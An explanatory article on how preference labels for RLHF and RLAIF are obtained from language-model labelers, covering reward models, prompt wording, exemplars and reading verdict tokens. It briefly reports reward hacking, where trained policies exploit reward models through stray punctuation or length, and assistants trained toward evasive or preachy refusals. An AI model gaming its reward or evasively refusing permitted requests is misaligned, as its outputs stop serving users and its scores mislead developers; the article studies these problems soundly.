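# How preference labels are extracted from a language model

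## What a preference label is and what it is used for

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers collect tens of thousands of these labels and train language models on them to produce more responses like the preferred ones. At first people supplied the labels, but since 2022 developers have also collected them from language models, which are given the prompt and both responses and asked which response is better. A language model in this role is a labeler (also called a judge, feedback model or autorater), and its answer is the verdict.

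Most people find it much easier to choose between two finished responses than to write an ideal one. Supervised fine-tuning, usually the first stage of training, teaches a model to imitate responses that people have written. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that such responses are expensive, and that qualities like politeness or tone are hard to define with a single correct text.

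### Example: two summaries of one post

Suppose a man writes to an advice forum. A company in another city has offered him a job, he has to answer by Friday, and he has not told his partner, who wants to stay where they are. The prompt asks for a one-sentence summary of his post. The policy, which is the model in training, produces two:

- Response A: "I have until Friday to accept a job in another city and don't know how to tell my partner, who wants to stay."
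- Response B: "I've been offered a great job in another city and I'm wondering whether I should take it."

Response B reads well, but it leaves out the partner and the deadline, and it adds a question for the forum that the man did not ask. Most people would probably choose A, but some would choose B because it is shorter and easier to take in. A label can therefore record how clear the win was, as well as which response won.

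### From two responses to a trained model

The standard way to use preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, and it has four steps:

1. Developers give the model a prompt and sample two responses. Sampling involves chance, so the same prompt can yield different text each time.
2. An annotator decides which response is better. The prompt, the two responses and the label together make one training example.
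3. Developers train a reward model on many such examples. This is often a language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number, and it learns to give the winner of each pair the higher number.
4. The policy writes responses to further prompts and the reward model scores each one. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

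When the labels in step 2 come from a language model, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The other steps can stay as they are.

The labels therefore affect the policy only indirectly, through the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores responses that no one has labeled, and training pushes the policy toward whatever raises the score, including features unrelated to quality. This is called reward hacking. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) noticed that their trained policies often ended summaries with stray periods and spaces, possibly because of reward hacking, and they removed these symbols before showing the summaries to human evaluators. Developers commonly add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as. This reduces reward hacking but does not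 eliminate it.

A consistent bias in the labels does not average out over many pairs. If a labeler tends to favor long answers, the reward model can learn that tendency and the policy can exaggerate it. Lee and colleagues warn of this kind of amplification and advise particular caution in fields such as medicine and law.

### Tokens, log-probabilities and softmax

A language model processes text in tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, digits or punctuation marks. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of those tokens comes next. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it.

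Multiplying several hundred probabilities below 1 gives an extremely small number, so software adds their natural logarithms instead. The natural logarithm of a token's probability is called its log-probability. It is 0 for a token that is certain to come next, −0.69 for a token with probability 0.5, and −4.61 for a token with probability 0.01.

Softmax is a formula that turns any list of numbers into probabilities that sum to 1:

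softmax(zᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The numbers 2 and 1 become 0.73 and 0.27. So do 102 and 101, because only the differences between the numbers count.

Suppose the labeling prompt ends by asking for a verdict token, "1" or "2". The labeler assigns some probability to each digit and a little to every other token in its vocabulary. Applying softmax to the log-probabilities of the two digits drops all the other tokens and rescales the two digits' probabilities so that they sum to 1. The rescaled probability of the digit standing for response A is the preference probability, which is the probability the procedure assigns to A being better than B. Lee and colleagues obtain their labels this way.

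### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward-model loss

A reward model scores one response at a time, while a label concerns two. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and comes from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects them:

P(A better than B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A. The formula is softmax applied to the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98.

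Because the formula uses only the difference between two scores, pairwise labels cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. Adding 10 to every response's score does not change any of the probabilities, so a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

The model also makes assumptions that real labels can violate. It rules out cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. In its basic form, it assumes that all annotators share the same preferences. Liu and colleagues note that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the scores.

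To train the reward model on human labels, developers minimize the average of this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser))

If the reward model gives both responses the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly therefore change its parameters the most.

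In this formula, the human label only identifies the winning response. An annotator who hesitated before choosing A contributes the same term as one who saw at once that A was better. A preference probability from a labeler can preserve this difference, and a cross-entropy version of the loss accepts the probability as a target.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the labeled pairs without a reward model. It replaces each score in the Bradley–Terry formula with a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the response to a reference model's. DPO is simpler to run, but carefully tuned online reinforcement learning can outperform it on harder preference data, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

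### Constitutional AI and the first labels from a model

Labeling by a language model entered this pipeline in December 2022 with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which described how the AI company Anthropic had trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. One motive was speed, since a change of objective would no longer require a new round of human labeling. Another was transparency, since a short list of principles is far easier to understand than the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels.

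Bai and colleagues used a pretrained language model to label which of two responses was less harmful. They had 182,831 prompts that people or models had written to provoke harmful answers, and the assistant produced two responses to each. The labeler then received the conversation, one of 16 principles drawn at random, and the two responses as options (A) and (B) of a multiple-choice question. Under one principle, the labeler had to choose the response that was less harmful and that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Bai and colleagues computed the log-probabilities of the two options, normalized them and used the result as the label. They kept 135,296 human labels for helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both sets of labels.

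Crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants found the one trained with AI harmlessness labels more harmless than the one trained entirely on human labels. The source of the labels may not fully explain this result, because the assistants differed in other ways. The crowdworkers had instructions to prefer, of two equally harmless responses, the one that explained its objection over the one that evaded the question. The earlier workers whose labels had trained the other assistant had no such instruction, and Bai and colleagues think their labels probably rewarded evasion. The two assistants also started reinforcement learning from different models.

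### Human and AI labels compared

Lee and colleagues, at Google, ran a more direct comparison, which first appeared in 2023. They took existing sets of response pairs with human labels, had a labeler judge the same pairs again, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. Each reward model then guided the training of its own policy. The labeler was PaLM 2 Large, and the policies were the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The baseline was the same small model before reinforcement learning. Human evaluators judged the results:

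| Task and measure | Policy from AI labels | Policy from human labels | Supervised baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization: wins over the baseline | 71% | 73% | – |
| Helpful dialogue: wins over the baseline | 63% | 64% | – |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless responses | 88% | 76% | 64% |

The small gaps on summarization and helpfulness are not statistically significant, and evaluators who compared the two trained policies side by side split almost evenly. The AI labels' lead on harmlessness is significant.

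Length accounts for part of the gain over the baseline. The trained policies wrote summaries averaging a little over 160 characters, against 132 for the baseline, and evaluators may favor longer summaries for their length. Lee and colleagues estimated that with summaries of equal length, the win rates would drop to 59% for AI labels and 61% for human labels. This correction removes more than half of each win rate's margin over 50%, but the two rates remain as close together as before. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after the length correction.

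The AI labels also depended on human judgment, because the team tried several labeling prompts for each task and used the one whose labels best matched human choices. The result is evidence that AI labels can stand in for human labels across a large training set, given a smaller set of human labels to tune the procedure. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

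PaLM 2 is a model family from 2023, so the percentages describe labelers of that generation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still supports a cautious form of the finding, describing AI feedback as competitive with human feedback in some settings.

### The choices between a judgment and a label

Two teams could give responses A and B to the same labeler and come away with different labels, because a good deal happens between the labeler's judgment and the number that enters training. The choices arise in roughly this order:

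1. What to put in the labeling prompt. It needs the forum post, the two summaries and a question. It may also contain detailed instructions on what makes a summary good, and exemplars, which are worked examples of the labeling task.
2. How to read the verdict. The team can use the probabilities of "1" and "2", or let the labeler write out an answer such as "The first response is better" and extract the winner from the text.
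3. Whether the labeler should write a rationale first, setting out the strengths and faults of both summaries before it gives a verdict.
4. Whether to show the pair once, or a second time with B in first place. Labelers can favor a response because of where it stands in the prompt, and averaging over both orders offsets some of this.
5. What to keep as the training target. A soft label is the preference probability itself. A hard label is 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. Clamping is a compromise that clips the probability to a fixed range.
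6. How to check the labels before training on them, for example by counting how often the labeler's winner matches the human choice on a sample of pairs.
7. Whether to train a reward model on the labels at all. The alternative is direct querying, in which the labeler itself scores each new response during reinforcement learning.

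## Writing the labeling prompt: instructions, exemplars and answer options

The labeler knows nothing about the task except what the labeling prompt contains. The prompt has to explain what makes one response better than another, and it has to end in a way that produces a usable verdict. Lee and colleagues built their prompts from four parts:

1. The preamble describes the task and gives the instructions.
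2. Exemplars are optional. Each one has a text, two responses and the right verdict, and it can also include a rationale.
3. The pair to label comes next. The original text and the two responses appear under fixed headings such as "Summary 1".
4. The ending is a short unfinished line for the labeler to complete, such as "Preferred Summary=".

Without exemplars, a prompt of this kind for responses A and B might read:

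> Below are a forum post and two summaries of it. Answer 1 or 2 to show which summary is better.
>
> Text – [the man's post about the job offer]
>
> Summary 1 – I have until Friday to accept a job in another city and don't know how to tell my partner, who wants to stay.
>
> Summary 2 – I've been offered a great job in another city and I'm wondering whether I should take it.
>
> Preferred Summary=

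### Why the verdict must be the next token

Lee and colleagues read the probabilities of "1" and "2" at the position immediately after the prompt. The prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", which makes a digit by far the most likely continuation, so nearly all of the probability should fall on those two tokens.

Suppose the prompt stopped after the second summary instead. The labeler might then begin with "Both", "Summary" or a line break, and the digits might have probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.0001. Softmax would still turn these into 0.8 and 0.2. The result looks like a fairly confident label, but the two digits together had only 0.05% of the probability, and the "1" may be the start of a numbered list. Adding the two probabilities before rescaling them reveals the problem.

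Some developers write the beginning of the labeler's reply themselves. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) did this with three small labelers when they wanted a verdict without a rationale. They started the reply with text such as "Rating A:" and read the next token. These labelers also had trouble with complicated answer formats and often left out the required brackets around the verdict, so the team removed the brackets from the format.

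The end of the prompt can specify the answer format less strictly if software will read the whole written answer. The prompt in *Codifying the Judge* (2026) asks for "A" or "B" with a justification. The first token of a reply may not be the verdict, because the reply could begin "Response A is better" or "A close reading shows", where "A" is just an article. The prompt also places the question and each response between opening and closing tags, which is a sensible precaution because a response can contain a line that looks like a heading.

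### A different principle for each label

The multiple-choice prompts in Constitutional AI each contained one randomly drawn principle and ended with "The answer is:". Bai and colleagues placed several exemplars in the same layout before each question, and each exemplar had its own randomly drawn principle.

The exemplars probably also helped to establish the format, because the pretrained labeler had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Lee and colleagues used labelers already trained to follow instructions, which makes a prompt without exemplars more practical.

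The 16 principles overlap but differ in emphasis. One is to choose the most helpful, honest and harmless response, another is to choose the more family-friendly one, and another is to choose the one that sounds most like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. Several discourage preachy or accusatory responses. Bai and colleagues had found that too much training could make their assistants overly harsh, or make them tell users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most provocative prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to improve this behavior.

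Each pair received one label under one principle, but the reward model learned from all the principles together. The cross-entropy loss is linear in its target, so the expected loss under a randomly drawn principle equals the loss for the average preference probability. If half the principles would give a response 0.9 and the other half 0.5, training pushes the reward model toward 0.7 for such pairs. This averaging requires no extra labels, and poor wording in one principle affects only about a sixteenth of the labels.

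Bai and colleagues observed that the reward model was notably more robust when they varied the principle across labels than when they used the same one for every label, but they give no measurement of this. They also tested adding principles at an earlier stage of training, in which the assistant revised its own responses, and measured no significant effect on harmlessness scores. Varying the principle is easy and reasonable, but the evidence that it helps is weak.

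### Short and detailed instructions

Lee and colleagues compared two preambles. The short one essentially asked which response was better. The detailed one resembled the guidelines that human annotators receive. For summaries, it defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality.

The definitions matter for a pair like A and B. A summary has poor "coverage" if someone who reads only the summary would miss several important facts about the situation. Response B does badly on coverage because it leaves out the partner and the deadline, and the question it adds counts against its accuracy. With the short preamble, the labeler can give more weight to B's brevity.

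The team tested both preambles on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task, with PaLM 2 Large as the labeler. The measure was labeler agreement, the share of pairs on which the labeler's winner matches the human choice. None of these prompts asked for a rationale:

| Preamble | Exemplars | Summarization | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short | 1 | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
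| Short | 2 | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed | 0 | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed | 1 | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Detailed | 2 | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed | 8 | 69.8% | – | – |

Without exemplars, the detailed preamble raised agreement on summarization by 1.3 percentage points and made less difference on the other tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest that summarization benefits more from instructions because it is more complex. With samples of this size, each percentage has a standard error of about 0.7 or 0.8 points, so many of the gaps in the table could be due to chance. The summarization sample also contained only pairs that the human annotators had been very confident about, and definitions might make more difference on closer pairs.

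Newer prompts still vary widely in detail. The one in *Codifying the Judge* gives a single criterion, how well the response serves the user's needs. Wang and colleagues listed seven factors, including relevance, depth and creativity, and told the labeler to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants. Their labelers still showed position bias despite the instruction about order.

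Small changes in wording can matter too. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, review earlier studies in which paraphrasing a prompt reversed the ranking of the models being evaluated, and reordering a rubric shifted the scores. Trying several wordings on a sample of human-labeled pairs is safer than assuming the most thorough one is best.

### Whether exemplars help

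In the PaLM 2 tests, adding exemplars did not improve agreement on summarization or helpfulness. The declines with one or two exemplars were mostly small enough to be noise. With eight exemplars, agreement on summarization fell to 69.8%, from 77.4% for the same detailed preamble without exemplars, which is too large a drop to be noise. All the prompts fit within the labeler's context window, so truncation did not cause the drop.

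Poorly chosen exemplars do not seem to be the reason either. Lee and colleagues selected theirs by hand for quality and range of topics. They then ran ten trials on summarization with the short preamble, each with one randomly chosen exemplar. The best of the ten reached 76.1%, the same as the prompt with no exemplar.

For harmlessness, by contrast, adding two exemplars to the short preamble raised agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%. Lee and colleagues used this prompt to produce the harmlessness labels for their main experiment. However, exemplars that contained rationales slightly lowered agreement.

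The team suggests that the labeler may already have understood summarization and helpfulness well, so that exemplars were unnecessary or distracting. If so, exemplars should help most where the labeler does worst. Without exemplars, agreement with human labels was lowest on helpfulness, yet exemplars did not help there. This counts against the explanation but does not refute it, because a labeler can understand a task and still fail to match human labels that are inconsistent.

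The wording of the harmlessness prompt is another possible explanation. The instruction is to pick the most harmful response, but the prompt ends with "Preferred Response=", which would normally suggest the better one. Both exemplars put the number of the harmful response after the equals sign, which makes the intended meaning clear. If the version without exemplars used the same wording, some of the 2.7-point gain may have come from clearing up this ambiguity.

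*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) reports a later result that fits this idea. It added one exemplar for each possible human judgment, using items on which the human evaluators agreed. In most cases this barely improved agreement. One exception was the fluency of summaries in the SummEval dataset, where agreement for Claude 3 Sonnet rose from 4.5% to 35.57%. Such low initial agreement suggests that the labeler was using the rating scale differently from the human evaluators, and exemplars can show how people use a scale. The paper suggests that exemplars helped little elsewhere because long and complex prompts may make the instructions harder to follow.

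### Balancing the verdicts in exemplars

Exemplars can also push the labeler toward whichever verdict appears most often in them. Ahmad and colleagues tested this by having Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, judge whether an answer to a question about a video matched a reference answer. The labeler saw four exemplars, each ending in "Yes" or "No". The team varied only these exemplars while the labeler judged the same answers.

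The human consensus was to accept 56.5% of 200 answers from one dataset. The labeler accepted 58.0% of them when one of the four exemplars was a "Yes", about 55% when two were, and 86.0% when three were. With three, it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. The pattern was the same on a second dataset, but the jump was smaller.

The size of the jump is uncertain, since only one set of exemplars had three "Yes" verdicts and that set also contained a different mix of questions. There was no matching drop when most verdicts were "No". Ahmad and colleagues think this is because the labeler already tended to accept answers.

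In pairwise labeling, the equivalent mistake would be to end three of four exemplars in "1". This could favor the first response, although the experiment did not test pairs. Labeling each pair in both orders would offset some of the effect. An even number of exemplars is easy to balance, while a single exemplar always favors one verdict. Lee and colleagues' harmlessness prompt has two exemplars, which end in "2" and "1".

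The choice of exemplars can also make a prompt look better than it is. When Ahmad and colleagues used one exemplar, measured accuracy ranged from 53% to 71% across five draws of that exemplar. The best draw appeared to add 16 points, but the average gain across the five draws was 5.9 points and not statistically significant. Some of the spread in accuracy may come from the model that answered the video questions, because it saw the exemplars too.

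These results favor starting without exemplars when the labeler can follow instructions. If a developer adds exemplars, for example because the labeler misreads the question or the scale, comparing several balanced sets is worthwhile. PaLM 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2023 and 2024, and newer labelers may respond differently.

### Two, three or five answer options

A prompt can require the labeler to pick a winner, allow a tie as well, or offer a five-point scale that also separates slight preferences from strong ones. Wang and colleagues compared all three formats. For the five-point scale, they gave the answers the values 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, averaged the values weighted by the probability of each answer's token, and used the sign of the average to determine the winner. They used the same method with fewer values for the other two formats.

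They used two benchmarks. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. From MT-Bench, a set of human judgments on chatbot answers, they took the 1,132 pairs on which every annotator chose the same winner. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the labeler was right, with a predicted tie counting as half:

| Labeler | RewardBench: 2 options | 3 options | 5 options | MT-Bench: 2 options | 3 options | 5 options |
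|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B with a rationale | 74.2 | 73.2 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without | 68.6 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 76.5 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o with a rationale | 88.6 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 84.7 |
| GPT-4o without | 90.5 | 90.4 | 89.5 | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.8 |

Two answer options worked best overall. The advantage was clear for the small labeler, which lost about 10 points on RewardBench when it used five options without a rationale. For GPT-4o, a much stronger model from 2024, the number of options made little difference on RewardBench.

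This test favors the two-option format because every pair in it has a clear winner, so a tie is never the right answer. Wang and colleagues also measured the squared error between the labeler's prediction and the average human judgment on all 1,814 MT-Bench pairs, including those on which annotators disagreed or saw a tie. GPT-4o without a rationale had its lowest error with five options, at 0.087 compared with 0.101 for two. Llama-3.1-8B still did best with two.

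Labelers also disagree about when to call a tie. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in model responses, eight labelers, including recent models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose between A, B and a tie. They used the tie at very different rates, which affected how often they agreed with one another. The best labeler matched the human answer only about half the time, and a majority vote of all eight did no better.

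With a tie option, the developer must also decide how to handle the probability assigned to a tie. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for a tie and 0.2 for B. Splitting the tie evenly gives A a preference probability of 0.65, while dropping the tie and rescaling gives 0.71.

Two options are a good default when the developer reads the token probabilities, because a close pair should give each option a probability near 0.5. A tie option is more useful when the software keeps only the written answer, since a forced choice wouldn't record how close the pair was.

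### Prompts that ask for the worse response

The wording of Lee and colleagues' harmlessness prompt creates another risk. In one exemplar, a user asks how to embezzle money. Response 1 avoids the question, and Response 2 describes several methods. The exemplar ends with "Preferred Response=2", which labels as preferred the response that training should discourage.

Before training, the developer has to reverse these labels:

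P(A better) = 1 − P(A more harmful)

When the labeling prompt asks which response is more harmful, a response's preference probability is one minus the probability the labeler assigns to it. If response A is listed first and the labeler gives "1" a probability of 0.2, A's preference probability is 0.8. Without this subtraction, training would make harmful responses more common.

Reversing the label makes it identify the better response, but asking for the worse one may still have influenced the judgment. Bai and colleagues once asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful response, and they suspect this may have contributed to the resulting assistant's evasiveness. A worker looking for harm may pay little attention to how well the other response explains a refusal.

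Language models can also be sensitive to this kind of wording. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) found systematic errors in simple numeric comparisons that depended on how the question was phrased. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes how the answer tends to drift toward "more", "less" or "equal" when the question contains that word. These were arithmetic problems with one correct answer, so it is unclear how far the effect carries over to preference labels.

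If a developer forgets to reverse an entire set of labels, the mistake is easy to spot because agreement of 72.1% would become 27.9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A partial error is harder to notice. If a prompt rotates through 16 principles and a developer accidentally words one of them to select the worse response, agreement would fall to about 69.3%, which could easily be mistaken for an ordinary difference between prompts.

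Measuring agreement separately for each principle would show which one is faulty. A simpler precaution is to word every question so that the chosen response is the one to reward, as in all 16 principles in Constitutional AI.

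## Reading the verdict: token probabilities or sampled text

With the labeling prompt for responses A and B ready, a developer has to turn the labeler's answer into a preference probability. There are four common ways to do this:

1. Take the log-probabilities of the verdict tokens and rescale them with softmax.
2. Have the labeler write one verdict, always using the most likely token (greedy decoding).
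3. Sample several verdicts and take the share that favor A.
4. Ask the labeler to write down a probability.

Suppose A is Summary 1 in the prompt and B is Summary 2, and the labeler's log-probabilities are −0.36 for "1" and −1.20 for "2". The four methods could give these results:

| Method | Output | Preference probability for A |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | −0.36 and −1.20 | 0.698 |
| One greedy verdict | "1" | 1 |
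| 16 sampled verdicts | "1" eleven times, "2" five times | 0.69 |
| Stated probability | "75%" | 0.75 |

The 75% is an arbitrary example, because the number that a labeler writes does not have to match the probabilities of its verdict tokens.

### Rescaling the log-probabilities

Exponentiating the two log-probabilities gives 0.698 for "1" and 0.301 for "2". These sum to 0.999, so all other tokens together have about 0.1% of the probability, and rescaling the two values to sum to 1 barely changes them.

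With two verdict tokens, the calculation reduces to one step:

P(A better) = sigmoid(−0.36 − (−1.20)) = sigmoid(0.84) = 0.698

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with log-probabilities in place of reward scores. A reward model that fitted this label exactly would give A a score 0.84 points higher than B's.

Reading the token probabilities takes one call and one output token per pair, and it has no sampling error. But it requires access to the log-probabilities, which many hosted models do not provide.

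### Taking a single verdict

Greedy decoding produces "1" here because "1" is the more likely token. With two answer options and a single prompt, greedy decoding always picks the option with the higher rescaled probability, so the two methods have the same labeler agreement.

The greedy verdict does not record the margin, so a pair where A has probability 0.51 and a pair where A has probability 0.99 both count as a win for A.

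With more than two options, the winner can change as well. If the labeler assigns probability 0.40 to a tie, 0.35 to A and 0.25 to B, greedy decoding reports a tie although A is ahead of B.

Many interfaces sample by default at a temperature of 1, so a single verdict is not always the most likely one. In this example, a sampled verdict would be B about 30% of the time. Temperature divides the log-probabilities before softmax, so values below 1 make likely tokens even more likely. A developer who wants greedy verdicts has to set the temperature to 0.

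### Sampling several verdicts

If the interface returns only text, a developer can estimate the preference probability by sending the same prompt N times and counting the verdicts. The standard error of the estimate is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

Here p is the true preference probability. For p = 0.698 and N = 16 samples, the standard error is 0.115, so estimates between about 0.58 and 0.81 are common. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, so with N = 64 it would be 0.057.

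The majority can also be wrong. With 16 verdicts, B would win more than half about 3% of the time, and the verdicts would split 8 to 8 another 5% of the time.

Estimates for clear pairs have a smaller standard error, but sampling can make the preference look certain. If the true probability of preferring A is 0.95, there is a 44% chance that all 16 sampled verdicts favor A and the estimate is 1.

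The share of samples that choose A estimates the labeler's own probability only at a temperature of 1. At 0.7, the expected share would rise from 0.698 to 0.77. More samples would not reveal the problem, because the share would converge to 0.77. Sampling also doesn't remove bias that comes from the prompt, such as position bias, because every sample uses the same prompt.

In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) used this method with GPT-4o mini to build a dataset of 9,500 pairs of reward functions for allocating a limited number of phone calls among mothers in a health program. They asked the labeler about each pair ten times to estimate how uncertain its preference was. With ten queries, the standard error can be as high as 0.16.

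Errors of that size matter most when someone uses the estimate for a single pair, for example to discard close calls. When a model is trained on the shares themselves, random errors partly cancel over thousands of pairs. Greedy verdicts don't have this advantage, because they round every close pair to 0 or 1.

### Asking for a probability in words

A developer can also end the prompt with a question such as "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that Summary 1 is better?" and divide the answer by 100. This takes one call and works with any interface.

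Kim and colleagues list a stated score as one of three ways to get a soft label, alongside repeated queries and token log-probabilities, but they did not use it for their own data. A stated probability is generated text, so it can change from one sample to the next. The model may also output mostly a few round numbers, which would limit how finely the labels can distinguish between pairs. Before using stated probabilities as targets, a developer needs to compare them with human choices on a sample of pairs.

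### Errors in reading the tokens

The total probability of the verdict tokens at a given position shows whether the labeler was about to give a verdict there. Wang and colleagues used this total to find the verdict in a longer answer. If the answer followed the required format, they used the position the format specified. Otherwise, they used the last position where the total was above 0.5.

When they found no valid position, they recorded a tie for a comparison and the lowest score for a rating. That rule is workable for a benchmark but risky for training data, because a formatting failure would receive the same score as a terrible response, and the other response in the pair would usually win. Retrying the prompt or dropping the pair is safer.

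**Several tokens for one verdict.** Many vocabularies contain both "1" and " 1", with a space in front. Suppose the labeler assigns these probabilities:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "1" | 0.40 |
| " 1" | 0.30 |
| "2" | 0.05 |
| " 2" | 0.25 |

Software that looks only for the versions without a space computes 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89 for A. Adding the probabilities of each label's variants first gives the correct result, 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B. The software has to add probabilities, since adding log-probabilities would multiply the probabilities.

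Letter labels have further variants, such as "A" and "a". In a structured answer, the digit can share a token with the quotation mark after it. Printing the most likely tokens for a few dozen pairs will usually show which variants the labeler uses.

**Scores with two digits.** Some models have a single token for "10", while others write it as "1" followed by "0". Suppose a labeler of the second type rates a response 9 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. The expected score is 9.4. But at the first position, the probabilities are 0.6 for "9" and 0.4 for "1", so software that reads only that position computes 5.8.

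The correct probability of a 10 is the probability of "1" multiplied by the probability of "0" after it. A scale that ends at 9 avoids the problem, and Wang and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 9 in most of their tests.

### Rating one response at a time

All the methods so far show the labeler both responses. In pointwise labeling, the labeler rates one response at a time on a scale, and the developer compares the two ratings. The developer can use the most likely score (the mode) or the expected score (the mean):

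expected score = Σ i × P(i)

P(i) is the probability of score i after rescaling so that the probabilities of all the score tokens sum to 1. Suppose the labeler gives response A a 0.2 probability of scoring 6, 0.5 of scoring 7 and 0.3 of scoring 8. The expected score is 7.1 and the most likely score is 7.

The extra 0.1 matters when comparing two responses. Suppose response B has a probability of 0.4 for a 6, 0.5 for a 7 and 0.1 for an 8. Its most likely score is also 7, so the responses tie on the mode. Its expected score is 6.7, so A is ahead by 0.4 on the mean.

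If the interface returns only text, the average of several sampled ratings estimates the expected score. With 16 ratings per response, A would have the higher average about 94% of the time in this example.

A difference of 0.4 points is not yet a preference probability. One way to get one is to imagine drawing a score at random for each response:

- A's score is higher with probability 0.47.
- B's score is higher with probability 0.17.
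- The scores are equal with probability 0.36.

Splitting the ties evenly gives A a preference probability of 0.65. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this method, which they call probability of superiority. When the labelers gave no rationale, its accuracy was within about half a point of that of the mean.

Pointwise ratings also suit procedures that need a score for a single response. When Lee and colleagues used a labeler to supply the reward during reinforcement learning, they computed the expected score on a scale from 1 to 10 and rescaled it to between −1 and 1. A linear rescaling would turn a score of 7.1 into 0.36.

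### How much the mean helps

Wang and colleagues compared the mean with the mode for four labelers: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a small model fine-tuned for judging. They had each labeler rate one response at a time, rate both in the same prompt, and simply choose the better one. They ran each task with and without a rationale, on MT-Bench and on the four categories of RewardBench. The mean was more accurate in 92 of the 120 comparisons.

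The clearest gains came from pointwise ratings without a rationale. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the labeler was right, with a tie counting as half:

| Labeler | RewardBench: mode | Mean | MT-Bench: mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 71.9 | 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 81.6 |

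Llama-3.1-8B gained the most in RewardBench's reasoning category, which consists of math and programming problems. Its accuracy rose from 64.8% to 81.9%. A correct solution and a flawed one can look much alike, so the model's most likely score may often be the same for both.

Ties explain most of the gap between the mean and the mode. On RewardBench, the two responses had the same most likely score in 35% of pairs for Llama-3.1-8B. The mode gets half credit for each of these ties, while the mean was right on 69% of them. This difference accounts for about 0.35 × (69 − 50) = 6.7 points of the 7.1-point gap. For GPT-4o, 17% of pairs were ties and the mean was right on 72% of them, which accounts for about 3.7 of the 4.0 points.

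On pairs without a tie, the mean and the mode were about equally accurate, so the mean helps mainly by keeping small differences that the mode discards. Rounding the mean to a whole number loses many of these differences, and it lowered accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B from 79.3% to 75.0%.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a finer scale, from 1 to 99, the mode still produced ties on 24% of pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and 20% for GPT-4o. The mode's accuracy on RewardBench did not improve for either labeler. On MT-Bench, it rose from 71.9% to 75.1% for Llama-3.1-8B but fell for GPT-4o. Ties may remain because labelers put most of their probability on a few familiar scores, such as 85 or 90, however many scores are available. The finer scale did reduce ties for the rounded mean, to 7% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3% for GPT-4o.

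The team also tried lowering each score according to how far the labeler's probabilities spread below the mean. This penalizes a response that might be poor according to those probabilities. The adjustment added about half a point on RewardBench and made almost no difference on MT-Bench, a small gain for a more complicated formula.

Using the mean instead of the mode made less difference when labelers rated both responses in one prompt. Without a rationale, GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench was 87.6% with the mean and 87.4% with the mode.

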